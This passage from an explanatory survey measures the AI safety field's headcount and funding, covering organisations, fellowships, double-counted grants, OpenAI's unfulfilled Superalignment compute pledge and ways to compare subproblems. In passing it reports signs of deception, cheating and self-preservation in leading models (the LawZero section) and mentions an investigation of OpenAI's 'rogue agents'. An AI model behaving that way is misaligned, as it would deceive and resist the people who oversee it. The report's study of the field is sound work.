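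Company teams grew alongside them. Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, and by 2025 it had the largest company entry on the list. Governments entered the field in 2023. Within two years the British institute had become the largest single employer on the technical list, with 50 technical FTEs and another 25 in governance. In 2025 both it and its American counterpart dropped the word "safety" from their names, so anyone counting groups by searching for that word would now miss them.

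Fifteen groups opened in 2024, more than in any other year, but most were tiny. Goodfire and Transluce, which both work on interpretability, had 44 FTEs between them. The other 13 had 39, an average of three each. Some were narrow specialists, such as Luthien, which was one person working on control. Ten groups that opened in 2023 had more staff than all 15 from 2024, partly because they had had longer to hire and partly because one was a government institute. Measuring growth by the number of organisations therefore makes 2024 look more important than it was.

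The table also seems to show a collapse in 2025. McAleese attributes this to compiling the list in September, before the year was over. New groups also take time to get noticed, so the latest year in a list like this will usually look too low.

### Closures and changes of mission

All three closures on the technical list happened in 2024, and none of them simply removed researchers from the field.

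Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from raising money or hiring from 2020, according to the institute's closing statement. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. According to The Decoder, its final report suggests that it should have put more effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty. The institute had stopped growing long before it closed, but not because of a lack of interest in its subject. Some of its offshoots, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already become independent. The centre had 40 non-technical FTEs in 2025, four times McAleese's figure for the institute.

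MIRI said in its newsletter that it turned to policy and outreach because it had become increasingly pessimistic that people would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. McAleese removes MIRI's 10 technical FTEs from 2024 and adds 5 under advocacy. This slightly overstates the change, because a member of MIRI's communications team said in a reply to Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before".

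The third to close was an alignment group at New York University led by Sam Bowman. He still works in the field, and now leads a team at Anthropic that tests models for misalignment.

A list of organisations can also miss the closure of a team. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, but McAleese's totals do not reflect this because he treats each company as a single entry of constant size. Recording such changes would require tracking teams within companies.

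### Training programmes

Most new researchers now enter through fellowships, which typically pair them with an experienced researcher for a few months. MATS, one of the best known, reports that 80 per cent of participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10 per cent founded organisations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, grew out of the programme.

Fellowships have multiplied, and one estimate from April 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete one that year. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the headcounts. If 80 per cent of 2,000 graduates stayed in the field, it would gain 1,600 people in a year, whereas growth of 21 per cent on 604 FTEs is only about 127.

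Several things could explain the gap. Some fellows prepare for work in governance, and some complete more than one programme. Others take jobs in companies and universities, where McAleese would have trouble finding them. MATS is also very selective, so its graduates probably stay in the field more often than those of shorter or less demanding courses. These explanations may all be true, but the gap is so large that many graduates are probably not finding full-time safety jobs.

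Fellows also complicate the count while they are training. If 2,000 fellows each work full time for three months, they supply 500 FTEs over the year, almost as many as McAleese's whole technical list. They spend much of that time learning, and they also take up senior researchers' time. Counting their time as equal to that of established staff would be misleading, but leaving it out would ignore some published research.

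The shortage of senior people is beginning to affect what the programmes offer. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes open to people outside the usual academic and company channels. Most do not require a doctorate. Two added in November 2026 were for experienced people: a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders, lasting six weeks to six months, and a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. If such programmes work, they may help research more than their few places suggest, because each senior recruit could supervise several juniors trained by other fellowships.

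### New groups, and the missing count for 2026

Nobody seems to have published a 2026 count of the whole field comparable to McAleese's. Extending his 21 per cent growth for another year gives about 730 technical FTEs, but this projection relies on a growth curve whose earlier figures are doubtful. The Glass.ai figures come from 2026 but cover only four companies.

New organisations have continued to appear. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio announced a non-profit that would put safety ahead of commercial aims, in response to signs of deception, cheating and self-preservation in leading models. LawZero had about 10 technical FTEs a few months after its June 2025 launch. In January 2026, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched AVERI, an institute that argues for outside audits of AI companies (Fortune, 2026). AVERI would probably belong on the non-technical list, although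 audits need technical staff.

Resolution, originally called Sequent, has the largest plans of any group. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported its launch in June 2026. It aims to have 40 to 80 FTEs within two years, which would make it one of the largest employers on McAleese's technical list. Resolution says its main grant depends partly on successful hiring, so it has a strong reason to grow quickly.

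Many of Resolution's people already worked in the field, at UK AISI and Timaeus, which are both on the 2025 list. Adding Resolution without reducing those two entries would count the same people twice. Resolution also recognises that competing for experienced researchers may make it harder for other groups to find them. If it reached 60 FTEs by hiring 40 people from existing safety groups, the field would gain only 20, unless those groups replaced the people they lost.

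The same problem affects smaller groups. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes Sampura Research, a non-profit that wants to combine human and AI judges to supervise models. Arb Research had named one of Sampura's founders, Rishub Jain, among the people behind Google DeepMind's safety work. Moves into companies are common too. Hashim (2026) notes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin left universities for Google DeepMind. Salaries several times higher and access to the models they study can both attract academics. Neither kind of move changes how many people work on AI safety, though it may change what they work on and how freely they can criticise a company.

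Some new companies are hard to classify. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started in June 2024, describes a safe superintelligence as its only goal and product, according to *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026). Anyone who accepts that description would count all of its researchers as working on safety. But the company also intends to make AI more capable, and McAleese does not include it. He does include Conjecture, another start-up that combines alignment research with building its own systems, with 10 FTEs.

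Classifying people by what they do would avoid relying on a company's claims about who works on safety. Whoever counts researchers for 2026 could ask every organisation how many of its staff had spent most of a given month on safety research, and on which problem. If each group also named those who had joined from another safety organisation in the past year, the researcher could distinguish growth in the field from movement between organisations. Some companies would refuse, as they refused Olson, but the answers from non-profits, universities and government institutes would still cover most of the people on McAleese's list.

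## Counting the money

A dollar is easier to define than a safety researcher, but published figures for AI safety funding disagree at least as much as the headcounts do. One reason is that people add up or compare five kinds of money that measure different things:

- An itemised grant is one award, such as the $6.9 million that Open Philanthropy gave Epoch AI in April 2023.
- A funder's annual total covers everything it says it gave or committed in a year, including grants it has not published.
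- A pledge is a promise of money or computing power, which may arrive late or never.
- Companies' spending on their own safety research goes mainly on salaries and computing power. Outsiders usually have to guess at it.
- Equity investment buys a share of a company. The investor hopes for a profit, and the company may spend much of the money on sales.

The same money can be reported more than once. Suppose a donor pledges $10 million to a foundation. The foundation includes it in its annual total and awards it to a laboratory, which announces a new grant. Anyone who adds up the three announcements will count the same $10 million three times.

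### One funder, several totals

Totals for a single funder can differ widely depending on how they are calculated. In a public dataset on the history of AI safety, the itemised grants from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) add up to $177 million, while its annual totals to 2024 add up to $305 million. The second figure is presumably larger because it includes grants that nobody entered individually. Adding the two figures would give about $480 million and count much of the money twice.

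The dataset lists about $28 million for technical safety in 2024. The funder's own figure for that year is $168 million, six times as much (Coefficient Giving, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*). That figure covers security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people) as well as technical research. It also counts commitments, so it can include money that recipients will get in later years.

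For 2025, Coefficient Giving reports $351 million on the same basis. A public listing of AI safety funders gives about $400 million, the sum of 226 grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds. This figure is probably higher because those funds also pay for work on AI policy. Coefficient Giving's total giving in 2025, around $1 billion, would be a much worse estimate because it includes global health and farm animal welfare. The organisation says that more than $200 million of the year's money came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna that has supplied most of its funding.

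Timing matters too. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. A person who counts grants on approval would record $138 million in one year. Spread over the periods they cover, the two grants come to

$\dfrac{70}{2} + \dfrac{68}{3} \approx 58$

or $58 million a year. Either method works if the counter applies it to every grant. The first makes a funder's giving look erratic, and the second requires knowing how long each grant lasts.

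One large grant also explains why the early figures conflict. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017, but according to the dataset, Open Philanthropy alone gave $43.2 million that year, up from $6.6 million the year before. Most of the increase was a $30 million grant to OpenAI for general support. OpenAI could spend that on anything, including making its systems more capable, so little of it belongs in an estimate of spending on safety research for 2017.

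Estimates for other funders differ as well. The dataset lists $144 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. An overview of the field's funding, last updated in January 2025, puts the fund's AI safety grants since 2019 at about $53 million. Part of the difference is roughly $35 million of grants made in 2025, and the rest may be grants for other causes.

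### Money that appears more than once

Recipients also announce their funding, and their totals overlap with the funders' totals. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies how AI systems fail, obtained over $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and an industry-backed AI Safety Fund. Adding FAR.AI's $30 million to a total that already includes these five funders' grants would count money twice.

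Some of the money may have passed through more than two organisations. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, began in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. If its contribution to FAR.AI came from that grant, the same dollars could be counted under Open Philanthropy, CSET and FAR.AI. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, got about 40 per cent of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Open Philanthropy also provided $5 million of the $20 million for a programme at the US National Science Foundation, a government agency.

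The Alignment Project has even more contributors. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026, new partners had helped raise the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 people and teams from 42 countries applied, and 60 projects won funding. That is an average of £450,000 each, with awards ranging from £50,000 to £1 million.

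The dataset lists the fund under the British government. This overstates public spending by at least OpenAI's share, and by more when the other companies and charities are also excluded. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes a contribution from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, to four of the projects. The money comes through a research programme of Canada's AI safety institute, so it could be counted three times, under the institute, CIFAR and The Alignment Project. The amount is also unclear. The headline figure is $1 million, but each team gets $165,000 for one year, which totals $660,000, or $1.32 million if every project continues for a second year.

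Two reports may also describe the same grant differently. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) says that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, but Coefficient Giving's own page lists more than $70 million over two years. The $36 million could be one year of the larger award or an earlier grant. Someone who assumed it was an earlier grant might add the two figures and credit Redwood with more than $106 million.

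The best way to avoid these errors is to count money once, when it reaches the organisation that will spend it on research, and to record where it originally came from.

### Promises and payments

The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and announced about $160 million in funding. FTX went bankrupt that November. Public records list $18.7 million in AI safety grants, including $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant called Elicit. A broader estimate for February to August is about $32 million. The fund also supported other causes, so unpaid grants don't account for the whole gap between these figures and $160 million. Some organisations had to return money they had already received, so recorded payments can overstate what recipients kept.

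Other pledges have fared better. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, announced $10 million for the AI Safety Fund, which later supported FAR.AI. The fund awarded $4 million in November 2024 and another $5.2 million in December 2025, so it delivered nearly all of the money, but it took more than two years.

A donation to a funder is also different from a grant to a researcher. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, but the dataset records $39 million in grants from the institute. The rest may pay for later grants or the institute's own work. Counting the whole donation as research funding for 2021 would have made that year's total larger than the total for all the field's earlier years combined.

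Much larger promises followed in October 2026. Anthropic said it would give 5 per cent of the company to a new public-benefit fund, and its seven founders said they would give away 80 per cent of their fortunes, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). The 5 per cent stake is worth $75 billion at the company's flotation valuation of $1.5 trillion. None of this money belongs in a count of safety research yet. The company had not published detailed plans for the fund, and one use it mentioned was payments to groups of people whom AI puts out of work.

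### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means the computing power needed to train and run models. The pledge was hard even for insiders to measure.

Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to one person familiar with the team's work, there was never a clear way to calculate the 20 per cent. It could mean 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 per cent a year for three years with most of the total in the fourth. If the team had received 3 per cent in its first year, OpenAI would have been 17 percentage points behind schedule on the first reading, 2 points behind on the second, and ahead on the third.

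The promise also applied only to computing power "secured to date", meaning what OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's computing power later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 per cent of the new total.

The team never got close to 20 per cent, according to about half a dozen people who spoke to Kahn. OpenAI gave it a much smaller share of the regular budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published some work, including the first weak-to-strong experiments, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. The $10 million in cash grants that OpenAI announced for outside researchers in December 2023 is much easier to count.

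The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, which did not respond to his questions. The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. But they agreed that the team was short of compute, and Leike's public complaint supports them. In May 2024 OpenAI could have argued that it still had three years to deliver the compute, but it closed the team that was meant to receive it.

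Some of that capacity may have gone to other safety work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would put more emphasis on testing models in development. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, since the company has not published how much compute the team received or what happened to it afterwards.

### From one main funder to several kinds

By early estimates, the field was small. The figure for 2017 was $9 million. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours put spending by the effective altruism movement at about $40 million in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that people spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. These figures cover different things, so they do not give a reliable growth rate.

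Open Philanthropy dominated funding in this period. According to the dataset, its annual total rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to a peak of $81.7 million in 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was the second-largest regular funder, giving about $30 million in 2023. Individuals also made occasional large donations. For example, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave $15.6 million to MIRI in 2021.

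The dataset's itemised grants total about $128 million for 2014–2019 (roughly $21 million a year), $242 million for 2022–2023 (roughly $121 million a year) and $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026 (roughly $134 million a year). The search for grants was more thorough for recent years, so some of the growth may come from better records.

Governments became important funders in 2023. That April, Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became UK AISI. The British research agency ARIA has put about $74 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. Canada, Australia, the European Union and the United States contributed smaller sums. The government entries in the dataset total about $339 million.

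Many of these entries are budgets of public bodies rather than grants to researchers. The £100 million paid for a taskforce whose work also included regulation and international coordination. The entries also leave out much of the ordinary university research that governments pay for. One estimate of academic work on AI safety, excluding the specialist funders, ranged from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on how much research in neighbouring subjects counts as safety.

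Investors entered the field at about the same time. The dataset lists $268.5 million of equity in five companies since 2023: Protect AI ($108.5 million), HiddenLayer and Goodfire ($50 million each), Gray Swan ($40 million) and Lakera ($20 million). Two thirds of it went to Protect AI, HiddenLayer and Lakera, which sell products that protect companies' AI systems from attackers. Their work is useful, but their funding is weak evidence of how much investors would pay for alignment research. The total also depends on which companies are counted. Anthropic, which describes safety as its purpose, had raised over $7 billion by January 2025. Including it would have made the total more than 25 times as large.

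Governments and investors have made the field less dependent on one donor, but Coefficient Giving's own figures do not show that they have replaced philanthropy. Its commitments for 2024 and 2025 total $519 million, well above the $339 million that the dataset lists for all governments in all years. The dataset understates philanthropic funding because Coefficient Giving had not yet published these totals when the compiler added up the money.

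### Awards in 2026

Coefficient Giving's lead grew in 2026, when it said it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant was $160 million for Resolution, Irving's organisation. This is almost as much as Coefficient Giving committed to its entire AI safety portfolio in 2024, and several times what The Alignment Project gave to 60 projects. The grant depends partly on hiring, so Resolution may not receive all of it. Coefficient Giving also approved an initial $10 million, 12 days after first discussing the idea, for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety.

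Decisions are faster because a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. This makes better use of staff time, which the funder describes as the main limit on its work, but fewer people check each grant for mistakes. Coefficient Giving defends giving large sums early by arguing that organisations need time to hire and plan before they can absorb a later wave of donations.

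The public listing of funders forecasts growth elsewhere, partly on weak evidence. It estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, directed $60 million in 2025 and will direct $350 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is about double the rise in the total on Longview's website, which went from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. A few big grants early in the year would make this estimate far too high. Longview also works on nuclear risk, and some of the money it directs comes from Coefficient Giving. Among the smaller funders, Schmidt Sciences gave 27 grants worth about $10 million in total in 2025 and may give $20 million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give between $20 million and $40 million.

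The Alignment Project may be moving the other way. In February the UK AI Security Institute said that applications for a second round would open in the summer. The institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A forecast that repeated the first round's £27 million would therefore have been wrong.

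#### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could become the biggest funder. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion of shares in the company and $26.8 billion of rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It granted about $41 million that year, roughly 0.025 per cent of those holdings.

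Almost none of that money went to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations across the United States. That left at most about half a million dollars for everything else.

The foundation gave more in 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on a tax filing that The New York Times had obtained, puts its approved commitments for the previous eight months at $1 billion across all causes, with several hundred million already paid out. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, says the foundation was finalising more than $130 million for a programme on the risks of AI. The programme's four areas are the safety of AI models, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, but the foundation has not published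 the actual division.

The foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's share price, as does much of the money that other funders hope for. Stan reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That forecast covers every cause, and it assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on the value of those companies. This could affect research that the companies would rather not see, since Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's rogue agents, relies on Coefficient Giving. If the companies' share prices fell sharply, such research might lose funding while the companies were also cutting their own safety teams.

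### What companies spend on their own research

Grants can be traced through announcements and tax filings, but AI companies do not publish what they spend on safety research. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's programme on AI risks, writes that AI companies are investing "substantial resources" in model safety, but gives no figure.

An outsider can estimate spending on safety by multiplying the number of safety staff by the annual cost of employing each one. Someone did this in about 2023 for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, assuming that each company had between 5 and 40 safety researchers. They took the cost of each researcher to be twice the salary, to allow for offices, taxes, equipment and computing power. The result was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

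Doubling wages to estimate total expenses was a compromise between the ratios at two non-profits. MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, and Redwood Research's were 3.3 times. Using Redwood's ratio would raise the estimate to about $53 million. Even that ratio may be too low for companies, which run much larger experiments.

More recent headcounts give a wider range of estimates. At $600,000 per person, the highest cost in the 2023 estimate, the 90 company researchers on McAleese's list would cost $54 million a year, and the 373 people Glass.ai found at four companies would cost $224 million. If each person cost $2 million including experiments, the total for Glass.ai's headcount would be about $750 million.

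Computing power could push the total higher still. If a company spends $10 billion a year on it, each percentage point that goes to safety research adds $100 million, usually more than the combined salaries of a hundred well-paid researchers. The percentage is difficult to find out, as the Superalignment case shows.

Companies would also have to decide what counts as safety spending. In a single training run, engineers might use RLHF to make a chatbot both more helpful and less willing to assist with crimes. A company could report all of the cost as safety spending, none of it, or whatever share suits it. A useful report would separate work the company would do anyway to sell its product from work it does only to reduce risk, and give the staff and computing power used for each.

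Companies also make contributions that appear in neither their grants nor their safety budgets. For example, OpenAI gave METR free model access for its investigation, which saved METR money but would not appear in a grants database.

### Annual funding by source

The estimates below count philanthropic commitments in the year funders make them, even if the money is spent over several years. The low ends of the ranges for other philanthropic funders allow for overlaps and for grants to other causes. The OpenAI Foundation's range runs from a quarter of its $130 million, assuming an equal split across the programme's four areas, to the $250 million in the public listing, which seems to cover all four. The government range assumes that most of the $339 million covers about three years. The range for companies comes from the headcount calculations above.

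The rows add up to between about $500 million and $700 million for 2025, and between $1.3 billion and $2.1 billion for 2026, excluding companies' internal research, academic work outside these programmes, and equity. Companies' internal spending is the largest uncertainty for 2025, because its range is wider than all the others combined. It could be anywhere from a tenth of the outside money to more than all of it.

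| Source | 2025 | 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $350–400 million | $1–1.1 billion | High for 2025; fairly high for 2026 |
| Other philanthropic funders | $100–155 million | $200–550 million | Medium for 2025; low for 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Under $1 million | $30–250 million | High for 2025; low for 2026 |
| Government institutes and programmes | $50–150 million | Perhaps similar | Low |
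| Academic research outside these programmes | $1–64 million, from an older estimate | No separate estimate | Very low |
| AI companies' own research | $50–750 million, possibly more | Probably higher | Very low |
| Equity in safety and security start-ups (not comparable with the other rows) | About $90 million, averaged over 2023–2025 | No separate estimate | Medium for the five companies; low for the whole market |

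## Comparing effort across subproblems

A funder needs more than totals for people and money to decide which problem should get the next researcher. Funders in AI safety often multiply a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness, a method from the effective altruism movement. This requires a unit for each factor.

### A formula for the next researcher

The value of one more researcher on a problem is

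$\dfrac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra researcher}} = \dfrac{\text{good done}}{\text{point solved}} \times \dfrac{\text{points solved}}{\text{1\% more effort}} \times \dfrac{\text{\% more effort}}{\text{extra researcher}}$

where a "point" is one percentage point of the problem. The first fraction on the right is importance, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. The points cancel, and so do the percentages of effort, which leaves the good that one more person would do. Neglectedness is then just 100 divided by the number of people already working on the problem.

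Paul Christiano uses nearly the same calculation in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He estimates that people lose about 10 per cent of the expected future by getting alignment wrong. He multiplies this loss by its elasticity to effort (the percentage by which 1 per cent more effort would reduce it), then divides by current effort.

Suppose two problems are equally important and equally tractable. Solving one percentage point of either would save 1,000 lives, and 1 per cent more effort would solve a tenth of a point. Ten researchers work on the first problem and 200 on the second. An eleventh researcher on the first increases effort by 10 per cent, and a 201st on the second increases it by 0.5 per cent:

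- First problem: 1,000 × 0.1 × 10 = 1,000 lives
- Second problem: 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50 lives

The next researcher does 20 times as much good in the smaller field, but this advantage shrinks as that field grows and disappears once it also has 200 people.

If tractability stays the same as a field grows, each doubling of effort brings the same amount of progress. The best division then gives each problem a number of people proportional to its importance multiplied by its tractability. A split of 200 to 10 would be right if the first problem were 20 times as important as the second. Wei Dai and Christiano agreed on a staffing ratio that follows this rule, with 20 people on one problem and two on another that was a tenth as important. Under this rule, effort is well spread when moving one person from any problem to any other would make no difference.

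A newcomer may do more good in the larger field if the small one cannot use more people, for example because it has nobody free to supervise them or no test bed for them to work on. If a newcomer to the small field had only a 4 per cent chance of finding useful work, they would save 40 lives on average, fewer than the 50 they could save in the larger field. The break-even chance is 5 per cent, so a 20-fold difference in size can outweigh a severe shortage of supervisors. But if the larger field had only 20 people, the small one would lose its advantage once fewer than half of its newcomers found useful work.

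A minimum effort can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose nobody can make progress on the first problem with fewer than 30 people, because it takes that many to build and run a secure test environment. The eleventh researcher would then achieve nothing, and neither would the twenty-ninth. A funder who could pay for only one person should choose the larger field. A funder who could pay for 20 should compare whole projects. Twenty more people in the larger field would save

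$1{,}000 \times 10 \times \ln\left(\dfrac{220}{200}\right) \approx 950$

lives, so the smaller project is the better choice if reaching 30 people would save more than that. Resolution's case for one large organisation partly depends on an argument of this kind.

The formula is also easy to misuse when few people work on a problem because others tried it and gave up. In 2016 MIRI planned a second agenda, on machine-learning systems, but its researchers later gave it little attention, mostly because they did not find the problems tractable enough. An outsider who saw only how few people worked on these problems would call them neglected and might assume average tractability. It would be better to ask the people who stopped working on them why they stopped.

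### Rating research areas with dots

Nobody knows what percentage of a problem 1 per cent more effort would solve, so people who apply the method usually use rough scores. In a 2022 post, Hendrycks and a co-author revisited the 2021 paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, added a few research areas to its list, and rated the areas with dots. Unlike the paper, the post explained how each area could reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

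They gave these ratings to four areas of alignment:

| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Who was working on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness: models that avoid gaining more power than they need | ••• | ••• | •• | A handful of people |
| Honest AI: models that state only what they hold to be true | ••• | ••• | •• | Few; a new area |
| Moral decision-making: models that understand ethical theories and act on them | ••• | ••• | •• | A handful of people |
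| Automated moral philosophy: models that produce original work in ethics | ••• | ••• | • | Nobody |

Multiplying the dots gives 18 for each of the first three areas and 9 for the fourth, which scores lower only on tractability. The ratings therefore do not help a funder choose among the first three. They vary so little partly because Hendrycks chose problems that suit experimental machine learning and that people can work on without making AI much more capable, which excluded many that would have scored badly.

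A three-dot scale also cannot show the differences that matter most in the formula. Fields of 10 and 200 people differ by a factor of 20, but two ratings can differ by at most a factor of three. Automated moral philosophy gets three dots for having no researchers, the same as power-averseness gets for having a handful. The formula would treat those cases very differently, and it cannot be applied to a field with no researchers, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

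The written reasons are more useful than the dots. For example, Hendrycks thought power-averseness had plenty of easy technical problems left because almost nobody had tried them, but he also thought it relied on sequential decision-making, a less developed part of machine learning. The post also raises the objection that no army would want a system that limits its own power. A researcher could therefore solve the technical problem without reducing the risk. Anyone rating tractability should say whether it includes persuading people to use the solution.

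Hendrycks notes that researchers in moral decision-making benefit from a course or two in normative ethics (the study of what makes actions right or wrong), but few have taken one. This limits how many people the field could use and would lower the value of funding it quickly. The post predicts that honest AI will soon be less neglected because the idea appeals to ordinary machine-learning researchers. Neglectedness ratings go out of date faster than the other two, so anyone using these ratings in 2026 would need to recount the researchers.

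Hendrycks also considers two effects that the standard formula leaves out. Extra safety research adds less if more capable models would solve the problem anyway, and solving the problem may itself make models more capable. Training a model on people's preferences between summaries has the second effect, since people prefer the summaries that smarter models write. Hendrycks favours work on honesty over work on truthfulness for a similar reason. Making a model's statements true usually means making it more accurate, whereas an honest model only has to state what it believes. A project that brings dangerous systems closer could have negative value per researcher, even if its problem is important and neglected.

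The raters were developing penalties and limits on power when they gave that area three dots for both importance and neglectedness, so they had an interest in the result. Their ratings may still be right. People who work on a problem know more about what is left to do, but they are also more likely to think it matters. A funder could ask the raters for their reasons but get the scores from people in other areas.

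### Papers and grants by direction

Counting is less subjective than rating, but it can produce precise figures that mean little. The public dataset on the history of AI safety compares the number of papers with the itemised grants for each research direction. Its compiler reports that attention to interpretability is about 37 times ahead of its funding. A reader could easily conclude from this that funders have neglected interpretability.

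The figure comes from the ratio

$G = \dfrac{\text{papers on the direction}}{\text{its grants} \times \text{average papers per dollar}}$

where the average covers the directions that have both papers and grants. A $G$ of 1 means that a direction has as many papers as its grants would predict. For interpretability, the dataset records only $1.04 million in grants, so $G$ is about 37. At the average rate, its papers would correspond to grants of about $38 million. Another $37 million, spread over the whole history of the field, would therefore close the gap.

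That much uncounted money is easy to find. Goodfire's $50 million of equity does not count as a grant, but it can still pay the salaries of people who write interpretability papers.

AI companies have also paid for much of the best-known research. At $600,000 per person per year, the highest cost in the 2023 estimate of company spending, 20 researchers would cost $36 million over three years. A comparison of attention with grants would include their papers but leave out their salaries.

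Even the record of grants is incomplete. The dataset's $764 million of itemised grants comes from only 79 entries, whereas the public listing of funders has 226 grants from just two of Coefficient Giving's funds in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $144 million appears only as totals for six years, so any interpretability grants within it can't be identified. Another $84 million has no specific safety direction. If just $4 million of that had gone to interpretability, $G$ would fall from 37 to under 8.

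The dataset records no grants for some directions, so $G$ cannot be calculated for them. These include RLHF, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and research on honesty and ELK. At least ELK did receive money, through ARC's prizes. For evaluations, the dataset has no itemised grants before 2024, although METR began testing models in 2022 under the name ARC Evals. From 2024 it records about $97 million, two thirds of which is the budgets of the Canadian, Australian and EU institutes. Counting an institute's whole budget as spending on evaluations may make that direction look better funded than it is.

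The dataset's compiler warns that both measures are proxies. The compiler also finds the opposite pattern in agent foundations, scalable oversight and governance, which have relatively more grants than papers. In governance, this may only be because researchers publish policy reports, which an arXiv search would miss. In agent foundations, it is partly due to the age of the search terms.

Even if better records confirmed that interpretability had many papers and few grants, a funder would still not know whether to give it more. Researchers might lack money for good ideas, or companies might already be paying for them. The ratio compares past papers with past grants, whereas the formula depends on the progress that the next grant would bring. The figure of 37 is good evidence that grants are a poor measure of the resources behind interpretability, but it does very little to show that the field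 is short of money.

### Who works on aligning superintelligence?

Counting people by research direction has a different problem if researchers disagree about which directions address the question. For example, Nguyen and Barnett (2026) wrote in *PSA*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, that almost nobody was working on alignment. They had met someone who assumed that a large part of the AI safety community was working directly on how to align superintelligence.

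Nguyen and Barnett listed only a few exceptions: ARC, "probably" Resolution (which had launched the day before), the parts of Google DeepMind that work on agent foundations and debate, and scattered researchers at universities or working independently. The list ended with two question marks. They put most other safety researchers in indirect work, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, control, policy and demonstrations of risk. They did not call this a mistake, and pointed out that neither of them worked on alignment either. After criticism, they called the original title "unnecessarily provocative" and narrowed it to direct work on "superintelligent alignment".

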